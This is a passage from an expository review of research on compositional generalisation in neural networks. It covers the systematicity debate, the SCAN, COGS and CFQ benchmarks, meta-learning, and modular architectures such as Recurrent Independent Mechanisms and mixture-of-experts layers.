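*Learning by Analogy* (2025) gives a more general condition. A new combination is safe if the inputs to each mechanism stay within the range that some training combination covered, and different mechanisms can rely on different training combinations. For example, if one mechanism produces an object's colour and another its outline, a blue rectangle and a green triangle together cover a blue triangle. They don't cover it if the surface pattern depends on colour and shape jointly, because neither example pairs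 blue with a triangle.

The share of combinations in the training data is therefore a poor measure of how hard the remaining ones are. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) proves a necessary and sufficient condition for such generalisation, verified with the proof checker Lean, and gives an example. The inputs are three binary digits, and training covers every combination except 100 and 110. Both values of every digit occur in training, but a 1 in first place never occurs with a 0 in third place. The six training combinations cover every input to a mechanism that uses one digit at a time, but not every input to a mechanism that combines the first and third digits.

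*Position* (2025), an article on the theory of learned representations, reports that most representation learning methods used in practice do not generalise to new combinations. It also describes more encouraging signs in language, at least in handling longer inputs and extending rules. The theorems on additive models do not show whether ordinary training on varied data is enough to give an unrestricted network a suitable structure.

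### Do modules come to specialise?

Dividing a network into modules doesn't ensure that each module learns one reusable mechanism. In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem mathematically for linear networks, whose outputs are weighted sums of their inputs. Their artificial task involves eight objects, each large or small, square or round, and red or blue. The network receives these three features and a label unique to the object. It must output a series of left and right turns that depends only on the features, along with a memorised routine specific to the object.

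A systematic solution would compute the turns from the features alone. Three objects are enough to learn this rule if their descriptions are linearly independent, which is true of 57% of random choices. Four randomly chosen objects are enough 91% of the time. A network could fit the training data equally well by learning the turns from the unique labels, but it would have to see all eight objects to learn every turn.

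Jarvis and colleagues prove that gradient descent never makes an undivided linear network fully systematic, even if it has a hidden layer. The labels are correlated with the correct turns, so the network always gives them some weight. Dividing only the output side doesn't fix this. The network becomes fully systematic only when one module handles the features and turns, and another handles the labels and memorised routines. If the first module receives any of the object-specific information, that module fails to specialise.

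This definition of success is strict. Suppose an undivided network trains on four objects chosen so that the three features are uncorrelated, and each label is a single input with the value 1. For an unseen object, the network would output 0.8 or −0.8 where the right answer is 1 or −1. The output isn't fully systematic, but choosing the correct turn would still be easy. The error grows if the labels are stronger or more numerous.

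Jarvis and colleagues tested the idea in a nonlinear network, using images of three handwritten digits side by side. The network had to identify each digit and also classify the three-digit number as one of a thousand categories. With separate streams for the two tasks, it identified the digits in new images almost perfectly. When the tasks shared layers, learning the three-digit numbers interfered with learning the individual digits, and the network did worse on new images.

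In both experiments, the researchers knew how to divide the task and built the division into the network. With real data, they rarely know this in advance. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module that is supposed to detect red but trains on many pictures of Ferraris. It may learn to rely on the logo or other features of cars, and then be of little use for finding a red ball.

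## Experiments on new combinations of known words and commands

Sentences are easier than images to divide into parts because they already consist of words. Many experiments on systematic generalisation therefore use language, often a small artificial one. They address a dispute that began in 1988 about the human mind.

### The argument from systematicity

In that year the cognitive scientists Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, criticised connectionism, which models the mind as a neural network. They defended the older "classical" view that the mind manipulates structured symbols, much as a computer program does. Their main argument runs as follows:

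1. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". No native speaker of English has one ability without the other.
2. Thought is systematic in the same way, because understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses.
3. The classical view explains this. If the mind builds both thoughts from the same parts (John, the girl and loving), then the ability to build one brings the ability to build the other.
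4. A connectionist network doesn't have to build thoughts from parts. It could have one thought without the other, just as a traveller can memorise one sentence in a phrase book and not the next.

They concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the psychological level, although a network might be the hardware on which a symbolic system runs. They also argued from productivity, the ability in principle to understand sentences of any length. Connectionists rejected that premise because people soon lose track of sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", but the argument from systematicity does not depend on it.

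Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument would also rule out networks that implement a symbolic computer, even though such networks can obviously handle structured sentences. He traced the error to their main example, a network with one unit per concept, which would switch on the same units for "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". A network can instead represent a concept as a pattern across many units, and that pattern can vary with the concept's role in the sentence. Paul Smolensky, Jeffrey Elman and Jordan Pollack had already built networks that did this.

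Chalmers accepted that such patterns make systematic behaviour possible without guaranteeing it. This leaves systematicity largely unexplained. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) gives the example of a language with only four sentences. A system that stored them as a list would behave perfectly, but the list wouldn't explain why every speaker knows all four rather than just three. *Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) points out that a network that explains systematicity by implementing a symbolic system is no longer an alternative to the symbolic theory.

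Behavioural experiments can measure whether trained networks recombine what they have learned, which is what matters for OOD generalisation, even though they can't settle what explains human thought.

### Jumping twice

Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced the best-known test, SCAN, in *Generalization without Systematicity*. It pairs 20,910 commands with the actions that carry them out. For example, "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK, and "jump left" becomes a left turn followed by a jump. SCAN has 13 words and six actions, and each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions.

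Researchers build a compositional test by withholding certain combinations from training. In the hardest version, the training data include "walk twice", "run twice" and thousands of longer commands, but "jump" appears only on its own. The network must then translate "jump twice" and every other command that contains "jump". Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations of recurrent networks, which read a command word by word and then produce the actions one at a time. The table shows the percentage of test commands translated without error.

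| Test commands | Best configuration for that test | Best configuration overall |
|---|---|---|
| Random 20% of all commands | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Commands that need longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", seen only on its own | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| Combinations with "jump", seen only on its own | 1.2% | 0.08% |

The networks did well on random commands after training on surprisingly few of them. With 1% of the commands in training, the best overall configuration got about 5% of the rest right. With 2% it got 54%, and with 4% about 93%. But even at 2%, the training set contained every simple command that appeared in the test set, so the network only had to combine commands it had already seen.

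The contrast between "turn left" and "jump" is more revealing, because training included left turns, but not jumps, within longer sequences of actions. The training set never combined the command "turn left" with anything, but left turns appeared in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left". When Lake and Baroni added eight combinations with "jump" to the training set, accuracy on the others rose to 38.3%. With 32 it reached 88.4%, though a person who understood "twice" would not need that many examples.

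The "jump" test is arguably unfair because, as in the blue triangle problem, nothing in the training data establishes that "jump" combines with other words in the way "walk" does. Lake and Baroni suspected that the setup was too opaque for a network, and *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation. But networks also made odd mistakes where they mostly succeeded. One could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

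Later tests took words that the network had already seen in many combinations and put them in a new combination, such as "jump around right". In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), recurrent networks generalised considerably but not systematically. Convolutional networks did better, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that their errors followed no rule either.

Built-in structure helped, as Bengio had predicted. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019), which he co-wrote, describes a network that processes word meanings separately from word order. It did substantially better on SCAN than other recurrent networks. This is evidence for that particular structure, on a language where word meanings never depend on context.

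### Questions and sentences

Two benchmarks from 2020 are closer to ordinary English. CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), by Daniel Keysers and colleagues at Google, tests how well a network translates questions about films and people into database queries. Its training and test sets use the same words and grammatical rules at similar frequencies but combine them as differently as possible. Early networks scored over 95% on a random split and under 20% on these harder splits.

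In COGS, by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, a model must translate a sentence into a logical formula that expresses its meaning. The test set covers 21 kinds of novelty. Eighteen are lexical, such as a noun that appeared only as a subject in training and appears as an object in the test. The other three involve new sentence structures, such as deeper nesting. Early networks scored 96–99% on ordinary test sentences and 16–35% on the new kinds.

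Those early scores understated what ordinary networks can do, partly because the networks had not been tuned for this kind of test. In 2021 Róbert Csordás, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber raised a transformer's accuracy on COGS from 35% to 81% by changing basic settings, such as when to stop training and how to encode word positions.

### Practising on thousands of small languages

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, changed the training data instead of the network. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), trains a standard transformer on 100,000 short episodes, each with its own invented language. In one episode, "dax" might mean a red disc and "fep" might mean "repeat the previous disc three times", so "dax fep" would mean three red discs. In another episode, the same words mean something else.

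In each episode, the network receives up to 14 study examples and must translate new phrases. The meaning of "dax" changes between episodes, so the network cannot rely on memorising the word and has to learn how to work out meanings from the study examples. After training, its parameters stay fixed, and it reads the examples for a new language as part of its input. This is close to the kind of meta-learning that Bengio proposed in his 2019 lecture.

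Lake and Baroni gave 25 people the same task, using a language excluded from the network's training. The participants saw 14 examples and translated ten new phrases. They were right 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any in the examples. The network scored 82.4% and 77.8% when the researchers sampled its answers according to their probabilities. When they took only its most probable answers, the network from the best training run made no mistakes.

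Lake and Baroni trained this network on typical human mistakes, in about the proportions they had observed, so its match with human error rates is less impressive than it looks. One such mistake, translating each word as a single disc, accounted for 24.4% of people's errors and 56.3% of the network's.

They also applied a version of the method to SCAN and COGS, creating many episodes by shuffling the meanings of the words. The table gives error rates for the same type of transformer with and without training on these episodes.

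| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, combinations with "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, combinations with "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, combinations with "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS, the 18 lexical kinds of novelty | 6.08% | 0.87% |

However, the meta-learning network got everything wrong on SCAN's longer sequences and the three new sentence structures in COGS. Shuffling meanings gives the network practice with new words but not with longer or more deeply nested sentences.

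Other methods have handled those cases. In 2020, Xinyun Chen and colleagues scored 100% on every part of SCAN with a neural network that controls a symbolic stack machine. By 2022, researchers had reached at least 99% on SCAN, about 95% on CFQ and 99% on COGS by prompting large language models to break each problem into smaller ones. All three benchmarks are therefore largely solved, and researchers now use them mainly to study how small networks learn from a training set whose contents are fully known.

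### Does practice make the test too easy?

A sceptic can say that meta-learning succeeds only because it brings the test inside the training distribution. Lake and Baroni largely agree. They write that the method works on new episodes that resemble the training episodes, even if an episode's phrases differ from its study examples, but won't extend to episodes of a different kind. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) found that 179 of the 200 validation languages used a combination of rules that had already occurred in training, if the names of words and colours are ignored.

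Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, reply that the problem ought to be solved this way. Ordinary training never rewards a network for recombining parts in new ways, so the network's failures may reflect a lack of practice rather than ability. People practise too, and Lake and Baroni note that children get better at learning words as they grow and that mathematics and programming take years of schooling.

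The reply is reasonable as far as behaviour goes, because working out an unfamiliar language from 14 examples is a useful skill, even if the network acquired it on similar languages. But the skill is specific to a family of languages, and Goodale and Mascarenhas found it tightly limited. They tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers and described as perfectly systematic. They generated 100 new phrases in the held-out language and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 phrases, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.

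One phrase had the form "red surround blue after blue thrice", where the study examples had shown the word for blue only on its own. The correct answer is three blue discs followed by red, blue and red. The network gave this answer for 46% of the assignments, or 70% if a different grouping of the words is also accepted. Accuracy ranged from 16% when the held-out colour was yellow to 62% when it was green. Goodale and Mascarenhas stress that the network could translate the nearly identical "blue surround blue after blue thrice". The answer there is six blue discs, which a network can produce even if it groups the words wrongly, so the comparison is weaker evidence against the network than it seems, and weaker than the variation between colours.

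The network had more serious trouble with new rules. All the rules in training produced between two and eight discs, and the network could not learn a rule that repeats a disc nine times or one that leaves it unchanged. It could not even copy the answer when the study examples contained it. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks without any rules of length four, the networks did not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although their training had included three and five repetitions. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect people would find this easy, but they didn't test any.

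### Why some combinations are harder than others

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) looked for better measures of difficulty than the share of combinations in the training data. They trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to strings of letters. Direct models learned only from final answers, while step-by-step models also learned to write out the result after each function.

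In one dataset, each function was a simple cipher, a fixed table that replaced every letter with another. Applying two ciphers in a row gives a new one, and nearly every sequence gives a different result. Direct models scored 0% on unseen sequences, even those of only two functions. Step-by-step models were almost perfect, because each step used a cipher they had learned in training.

In the other dataset, the functions did things like sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels. Direct models often did well on it. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to composition equivalence, which means that two different sequences of functions amount to the same overall function. For example, sorting a string before finding its most common letter doesn't change the result. A model that has learned one sequence can then answer for the other without combining any functions. Direct models scored between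 70% and 80% when every test sequence was equivalent to a training sequence, and close to zero when none was.

This result depends on a very loose definition of equivalence. Pruthi and colleagues counted two sequences as equivalent if their outputs matched on just 1% of inputs, and they also grouped sequences that were linked only through other sequences. When they required matches on 95% of inputs, direct models scored 84% on test sequences with no equivalent in training. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this score to partial overlaps that the stricter definition misses. That is plausible, but it means that direct models can handle sequences whose outputs match those of familiar sequences on only some inputs. The cipher results are clearer evidence that direct models don't combine functions in general.

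The other factor is module coverage, which compares how often each function appears in each position, or beside each of the other functions, in training and in testing. Accuracy fell steadily for both types of model as the positions in training and testing diverged. Step-by-step models therefore still depend on training examples that put each function in positions similar to those in the test. This fits the older results on SCAN, where the training data contained left turns in many positions but jumps only on their own.

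Composition equivalence also matters outside toy problems. When Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama 3-8B to predict the output of computer programs, it improved substantially on new programs that did the same job as ones in its training set, but very little on other new programs.

### Longer sequences

Length generalisation, the ability to handle sequences longer than any in training, is the closest experimental counterpart of productivity. In SCAN, the training commands needed at most 22 actions and the test commands needed between 24 and 48. The recurrent networks succeeded almost exclusively on the test commands needing the fewest actions.

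The networks failed partly because they stopped at the wrong point. When Lake and Baroni forced them to produce the right number of actions, the best score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. Even then, accuracy fell from about 96% on commands that need 24 actions to 23% on those that need 48.

Transformers have a further difficulty because they process all the words at once and need separate information about word order. With absolute position encodings, each item carries a number for its place in the sequence. If no training sequence has more than 22 items, the network has never learned what to do with item 30. Relative encodings give the distance between two items instead, so neighbours are one step apart wherever they occur. With this change, Csordás and colleagues reached 100% on a slightly easier version of SCAN's length test, with training sequences of up to 26 actions. In 2023, Anian Ruoss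 and colleagues drew the position numbers at random from a much larger range during training, while keeping them in order, so the network had already been trained on high numbers when it was tested on longer sequences. This raised accuracy on those sequences by an average of 12 percentage points across 15 algorithmic tasks.

Writing out intermediate results also helps, within limits. Pruthi and colleagues' step-by-step models worked well when a test sequence had nearly as many functions as those in training, and much less well when the number differed more. The researchers padded every sequence to the same total length, so running out of position numbers can't explain the worse performance. The mix of functions in each position had changed, so some of the apparent length problem is again a problem of coverage. Relative position encodings made these models less sensitive to such changes.

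### From invented languages to real ones

With artificial languages, researchers know exactly what a network has seen, so they can leave one kind of combination out of its training and measure the effect. With text from the internet, they would have to guess whether a test phrase was new. However, these languages are far more regular than English, in which "fast" means different things in "fast car" and "fast food". A network that applied every rule without exception would score 100% on SCAN and still misunderstand many ordinary phrases.

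It is also uncertain whether networks that fail on SCAN fail in the same way on natural language. Lake and Baroni ran a small test of this in their first study, training a recurrent network to translate 10,000 short English sentences into French. They added the invented adjective "daxy" in a single sentence, "I am daxy", which they repeated 1,000 times. The network translated only one of eight new sentences with "daxy" correctly, but got all eight right with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions in training. The weakness was therefore not limited to SCAN. But in a larger training set, a real word will usually appear in many different sentences.

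## Experiments on modular architectures

Lake and Baroni made a standard transformer generalise more systematically by changing its training data, whereas Bengio's programme relies mainly on changing the network itself, especially by dividing it into modules.

### Modules that update only when needed

The design that Bengio presented in his 2019 lecture comes from *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019). It suits systems like a set of bouncing balls, which move independently except when they collide. In an ordinary recurrent network, every part of the internal state can affect every other part. To keep six unrelated processes apart, the network would have to learn to set five-sixths of these connections to zero. Goyal and colleagues instead start with several small recurrent networks, typically five or six, each with its own state and parameters. At every time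 step, the whole network does the following:

1. Each module computes a query from its current state. Attention compares the query with a key for each element of the input and gives the module a weighted mix of those elements. One element is an empty "null" input, which gets most of the weight when nothing else is relevant to the module.
2. The network ranks the modules by how little weight they gave to the null input and activates a fixed number of them, such as the top four of six.
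3. Each active module updates its state using its own parameters. The others keep their states unchanged, so they can store information for later.
4. The active modules read from all the modules, including the inactive ones, through a second attention operation, and add the result to their own states.

The modules are trained end to end, meaning that training adjusts all the parameters together to reduce the error on the task. Nobody assigns a job to any module, but researchers hope that different modules will come to handle different mechanisms.

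In one test, networks had to read a short string of characters, wait through 50 blank steps and then reproduce the string. When Goyal and colleagues extended the wait to 200 steps, the modular network's error stayed at 0.00, while the error rose to 0.54 for a transformer and to at least 3.56 for a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the standard recurrent design. The set of active modules changed visibly during the blank period, which suggests some specialisation.

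Another test used MNIST's handwritten digits, which the networks read one pixel at a time. The researchers trained the networks on low-resolution images and tested them on higher-resolution ones, which produce longer sequences. The table gives the percentage of digits classified correctly, averaged over three runs. The relational memory core is an earlier network whose memory slots also exchange information through attention.

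| Network | 16 × 16 pixels | 19 × 19 pixels | 24 × 24 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six modules, four active | 90.0 | 73.4 | 38.1 |
| Six modules, five active | 88.3 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
| Six modules, all active | 85.5 | 56.2 | 30.9 |
| LSTM with a state of the same size | 84.5 | 52.2 | 21.9 |
| Relational memory core | 89.6 | 54.2 | 27.8 |
| Transformer | 91.2 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

With four active modules, the network clearly did best at the higher resolutions, although it still misclassified most of the largest images. With five, it did worse than the LSTM at 19 × 19. With all six active, there was no competition between modules, yet the network still beat every baseline in the table at both higher resolutions. Competition may therefore help, but it can't fully explain the network's advantage.

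Goyal and colleagues also trained networks to predict the motion of four balls and tested them on six to eight, and vice versa. The modular network did substantially better than an LSTM in both cases, and doubling the LSTM's size barely changed the gap. In a game where an agent has to fetch a particular object, the modular network performed perfectly when the distracting objects were familiar. It did worse when they were unfamiliar, but still far better than the LSTM.

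The researchers write that "our goal is not to outperform highly optimized baselines", and that they wanted to show the approach working on a range of tasks. The results are therefore good evidence that this design can help under several kinds of shift, but weaker evidence that it would beat an ordinary network tuned equally carefully for the same tasks.

Later versions mostly changed how the modules communicate. Mittal, Lamb and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Combine Top-Down and Bottom-Up Signals in Recurrent Neural Networks*, stacked the modules in layers that exchange information in both directions. When they replaced more of an image's pixels with random values, the network relied more on its higher layers, much as people rely more on prior knowledge when they can't see well.

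Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, replaced direct communication between modules with a small shared memory, an idea borrowed from global workspace theory. Attention determines which modules write to the memory, and every module then reads from it. With 100 modules, attention from every module to every module takes 10,000 comparisons, whereas writing to and reading from eight memory slots takes 1,600.

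The messages between modules can also be restricted. In *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021) cut each message into segments and replaced each segment with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. With 15 segments and 30 entries, the modules can still send about 10²² different messages, but small differences between segments matched to the same entry disappear. Liu and colleagues report that this substantially improved systematic generalisation in modular networks, transformers and graph networks. They also prove a tighter bound on the gap between training error and true error. The bound assumes that the training and test data come from the same distribution, so it doesn't explain the improvement on new combinations.

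### Connecting the modules correctly

In these networks, attention decides at each step which modules exchange information. Designers can also fix the connections by hand to test how much the arrangement matters. Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) did this in *Systematic Generalization*, using a dataset called SQOOP. Each image contains five letters or digits in random positions, and each question asks whether one of them is left of, right of, above or below another. With 36 characters and four relations, there are 5,040 possible questions.

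In the hardest version, each character appears as the first item in a question with only one partner, so training covers 144 questions. A network may have answered whether A is left of B, but never whether A is left of C. Both characters in a question always appear in the image, along with others that make guessing difficult. Every version has a million training examples, so the versions differ in the variety of questions, not the amount of data.

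Two general-purpose networks, MAC and FiLM, made almost no errors when training covered every question. In the hardest version of the task, MAC got 13.7% of new questions wrong and FiLM 34.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Two other general-purpose networks didn't learn the task in any version.

The researchers compared these with neural module networks, which assemble modules to suit the question. Their version always used three modules, in one of two main layouts:

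- In the tree, one module processes the image according to the first character and another according to the second. The last module receives both results and judges the relation.
- In the chain, the modules for the first character, the second character and the relation work in sequence, each receiving only the output of the one before.

The tree was almost perfect even in the hardest version, where the chain did barely better than guessing and worse than MAC and FiLM. The chain learned the task easily when training covered every question. Giving each of its modules direct access to the image made it about as accurate as the general-purpose networks. The chain probably failed because the module for the second character receives only the first module's output. If A always appears with B in training, the module for B can adapt to the output for A and then fail on the output for C.

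Dividing a network into modules is therefore not enough, because dividing it wrongly can be worse than not dividing it at all. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about built-in knowledge in general. They want researchers to test how the benefits of such knowledge depend on whether it still holds in the new setting.

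Bahdanau and colleagues knew the right layout for SQOOP. To find out whether a network could discover it, they let training adjust the probability of using the tree instead of the chain. They tried two kinds of module. In "residual" modules, the word in the question determines all the weights. "Find" modules share one set of weights, and the word only rescales their activity. The table shows the average percentage of errors on new questions.

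| Initial probability of the tree | Residual, one partner | Find, one partner | Residual, 18 partners | Find, 18 partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31.9 | 47.5 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the hardest version, networks that started with a 10% chance of using the tree layout moved during training towards the chain layout, which fits the training questions well enough. Bahdanau and colleagues consider even 10% a very lucky start, since a harder task would have far more than two possible layouts. With 18 partners per character, all the networks made few errors, whatever their starting probability.

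The results were similar when the researchers fixed the tree but let each module learn which words to respond to. The average error was 27.2% with one partner, 2.8% with two and 0.2% with 18. With two partners, nine of the ten runs were almost perfect, compared with one of ten for MAC. So the modular design still helped when the network had to learn part of the structure, but it needed slightly more varied questions.

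General-purpose networks sometimes learned a suitable structure on their own. In three of 15 runs on the hardest version, MAC's error rate was only about 0.5%. In those runs, one of its processing steps consistently attended to the first character and another to the second.

D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, gave their networks the correct layout and varied how finely they divided the work. Some networks used a single module for every subtask, some used one module for all the colours and another for all the shapes, and some used a separate module for each colour, each shape and so on. They also tried dividing different stages of the network, including the image encoder, which turns pixels into features. Most earlier designs had left the encoder undivided.

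Their main tests used coloured digits with 450 possible combinations of digit, colour, size and brightness. The intermediate division worked best, especially in the image encoder, and in some cases the gap between designs was about 15 percentage points. Training on ten times as many images of the same combinations didn't raise accuracy on new combinations.

The same idea gave a smaller improvement on CLEVR-CoGenT, a set of rendered three-dimensional scenes in which cubes and cylinders swap colours between training and testing. Separate encoders for groups of subtasks raised accuracy on new combinations from 73.2% to 77.3%, but accuracy on familiar combinations fell from 98.0% to 94.4%. Accuracy rose from 40% to 52% on questions about an object's shape, but fell from 89% to 79% on questions about whether two objects had the same shape. D'Amario and colleagues also had to choose the groups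 of subtasks by hand.

### Measuring specialisation

None of these experiments measured directly how well modules come to match the mechanisms behind the data. The most thorough test of that is *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022), which trained about 20,000 networks on artificial data made from known rules. Each example contains some numbers and a label for the rule that applies to them. With the numbers 1 and 2, for instance, the right answer might be 3 under an addition rule and 2 under a multiplication rule. The researchers used between two and 32 rules and gave each modular network exactly as many modules as there were rules. They compared four types of network:

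- A monolithic network is undivided and receives the numbers and the rule label together.
- In a modular network, every module receives the same information and produces both an answer and a confidence score. The final answer is the average of the modules' answers, weighted by confidence.
- A rule-selected network is similar, but the weights depend only on the rule label, so the other numbers can't distract it.
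- In a perfectly specialised network, the researchers assign one module to each rule in advance.

A modular network can go wrong in two ways. Collapse means that it neglects some of its modules. For R equally common rules, one measure of collapse is

1 − R · (average weight of the least-used module)

This is 0 if the network uses all modules equally and 1 if it never uses one of them. Poor specialisation means that modules don't match rules. One measure of this is

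1 − I/log R

where I is the mutual information between rules and modules, which is how much knowing the rule reveals about the module in use. This is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the rule makes no difference.

A network with four rules and four modules might give two of the rules a module each, use a third module for the other two rules and never use the fourth module. Its collapse score would be 1, the worst possible, but its specialisation score would be a fairly good 0.25. A network that chose modules at random would have no collapse and no specialisation, so using every module does not prove that they do different things.

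Perfectly specialised networks did best in most of the comparisons. Their advantage was large when there were many rules, both on data from the training distribution and after a distribution shift. With only a few rules, monolithic networks often did about as well or better. This is probably because a monolithic network has to fit all the rules into the same parameters, where learning one can interfere with another. That causes little difficulty with two rules but more with 32, while each specialised module has only one rule to learn in either case.

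Ordinary modular networks usually beat monolithic ones, but often only by a small margin. Mittal and colleagues attribute this to poor specialisation. Both collapse and the mismatch between modules and rules became worse as the number of rules grew, so specialisation was poorest where it would have helped most. Rule-selected networks had somewhat less collapse and specialised slightly better, but still far from perfectly. Selecting modules with the right information was therefore not enough to divide up the work well.

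The modular networks could represent the perfectly specialised solution, so the problem lay in training. Training rewards only a correct final answer, which several modules can produce together without specialising. The training signal that reaches a module's answer is also proportional to the module's weight, so a module with little weight early on learns slowly and may never become useful enough to gain more weight. Jarvis and colleagues found a similar difficulty when they analysed linear networks.

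The study is strong evidence that dividing a network into modules doesn't by itself make them specialise, but it is a limited test of Bengio's argument. The training data were unlimited, whereas Bengio's argument predicts the largest benefit when data are scarce. The shifts were also simple, with more widely spread inputs or sequences of a different length. None required the network to combine familiar rules in a new way, which is where specialised modules should help most. On the other hand, the networks were given the rule label and the right number of modules, which real data would not provide. Mittal and colleagues conclude that modular networks need further inductive biases to specialise well.

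### Building in the division or learning it

One such bias is to tell the network which attributes to separate. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 vision models to name attributes such as the shape, colour and size of an object. They then tested the models on combinations missing from the training data, and varied how many attributes each test image shared with its closest training image. Almost every model was perfect on familiar combinations, and none could handle attribute values it had never seen. Between these extremes, accuracy usually rose with the number of shared attributes, even with the same amount of training data.

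Models with a separate network for each attribute scored 21 percentage points higher on average than the best ordinary design, but they needed several times as many parameters. The researchers therefore designed attribute-invariant networks, in which each attribute has its own first layer and final classifier but shares all the layers in between. If the model gets a colour wrong, the correction changes the first layer for colour but not the one for shape.

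The table compares the three designs, all based on the standard network ResNet-18, on four of the six datasets. It gives the percentage of images with new combinations for which the model named every attribute correctly.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Attribute-invariant network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6 | 54.0 | 70.8 |
| I-RAVEN | 11.3 | 66.2 | 76.1 |
| Cars3D | 33.9 | 43.9 | 46.7 |
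| CLEVR | 24.7 | 54.3 | 54.0 |

Across all six datasets, attribute-invariant networks improved on the ordinary network by 23 percentage points on average, with only 6% to 16% more parameters. The increase in computation is larger than the increase in parameters, because the shared part processes the image again for each attribute. The middle layers still learn from every attribute, and Camposampiero and colleagues don't claim that the design guarantees full separation.

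These large improvements suggest that built-in structure helps models handle new combinations of known attributes. But someone must decide which attributes matter and label them in the training data. The method is therefore most useful for tasks like sorting products by colour and size, and much less useful for recognising a cow in an unfamiliar landscape, where nobody has a complete list of the relevant attributes.

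Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, tried to make a network learn the division on its own. The network had to learn four unrelated functions, each mapping one of four inputs to one of four outputs. An ordinary, fully connected network mixed the inputs in its early layers and unmixed them later, which gives the same answers as the obvious solution of four separate pathways.

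The researchers then added random noise to each unit during training. Noise of constant size made no difference, but separate pathways appeared when the noise grew with the unit's activity. For one hidden layer, the expected extra error from the noise is

σ² · Σ W² · |h|^α

where σ is the strength of the noise, h is a unit's activity, W is the weight of a connection leading out of it, and the sum covers all such connections. If α is 0, the noise has constant size and the expression only penalises large weights, so the network gains nothing by keeping the inputs apart. If α is 1 or 2, activity is costly too. In nonlinear networks, this favours units that respond to only one input. Adding a similar penalty directly to the training objective also produced separate pathways, without any noise.

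Discovering the pathways took a lot of data. To learn that the first output does not depend on the second input, a network needs training examples that are close together in every direction. Qian and colleagues estimate that the number required is roughly proportional to D·mᴰ, where D is the number of inputs and m is the number of examples needed for one input alone. If m is 10, going from four inputs to eight multiplies the requirement by 20,000. Their simulations also showed exponential growth. Goyal and Bengio suspected that making up for missing built-in structure could take exponentially more data, and this small example supports them, at least for a learner that starts with no information about how the task divides.

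A network with separate pathways from the start did much better outside its training data. In one test, networks learned a bell-shaped function over a disc from training data covering only two opposite quarters. The modular network was about as accurate on the two unseen quarters as on the others, while two networks without separate pathways did much worse there. The training data covered the full range of each module's coordinate, so only the combinations of coordinates were new.

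Even then, two or three of the 20 modular networks learned a function that matched the hill on the training quarters but had a ridge in the unseen ones. A modular structure rules out many wrong solutions, but not necessarily all.

### Mixture-of-experts layers in large models

Many current large language models contain mixture-of-experts layers, which look like a large-scale success for modularity. Each layer has many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each word or part of a word and sends the input to only a few. This routing resembles the selection step in Recurrent Independent Mechanisms. The modular networks that Mittal and colleagues tested are a simple kind of mixture of experts.

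The success of these models is not by itself evidence for Bengio's hypothesis. Designers use expert layers largely because they add parameters without a matching increase in computation, and the extra parameters could improve a model even if its experts had no distinct roles. Mittal and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was unclear whether the gains from such systems came from specialisation or from something else, such as easier training.

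Developers often train the router to spread its inputs evenly across the experts. This prevents collapse, but an even spread doesn't show that the experts have specialised, because a router that chose at random would also produce one. Experts could also specialise in ways that don't help with new combinations, for example by handling punctuation or a particular language. Better evidence would come from training a mixture of experts and an undivided network on the same data with the same amount of computation, then testing both on new combinations. If the mixture did better, researchers would still need to check that its experts handled distinct, reusable operations, and that the advantage shrank when they disrupted that division of labour.

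## Experiments on the amount and variety of training data

The main alternative to building structure into a network is to give it more data, more varied data or more parameters. Researchers who have tested this remedy seem to disagree about whether it works, partly because "more data" can mean several things.

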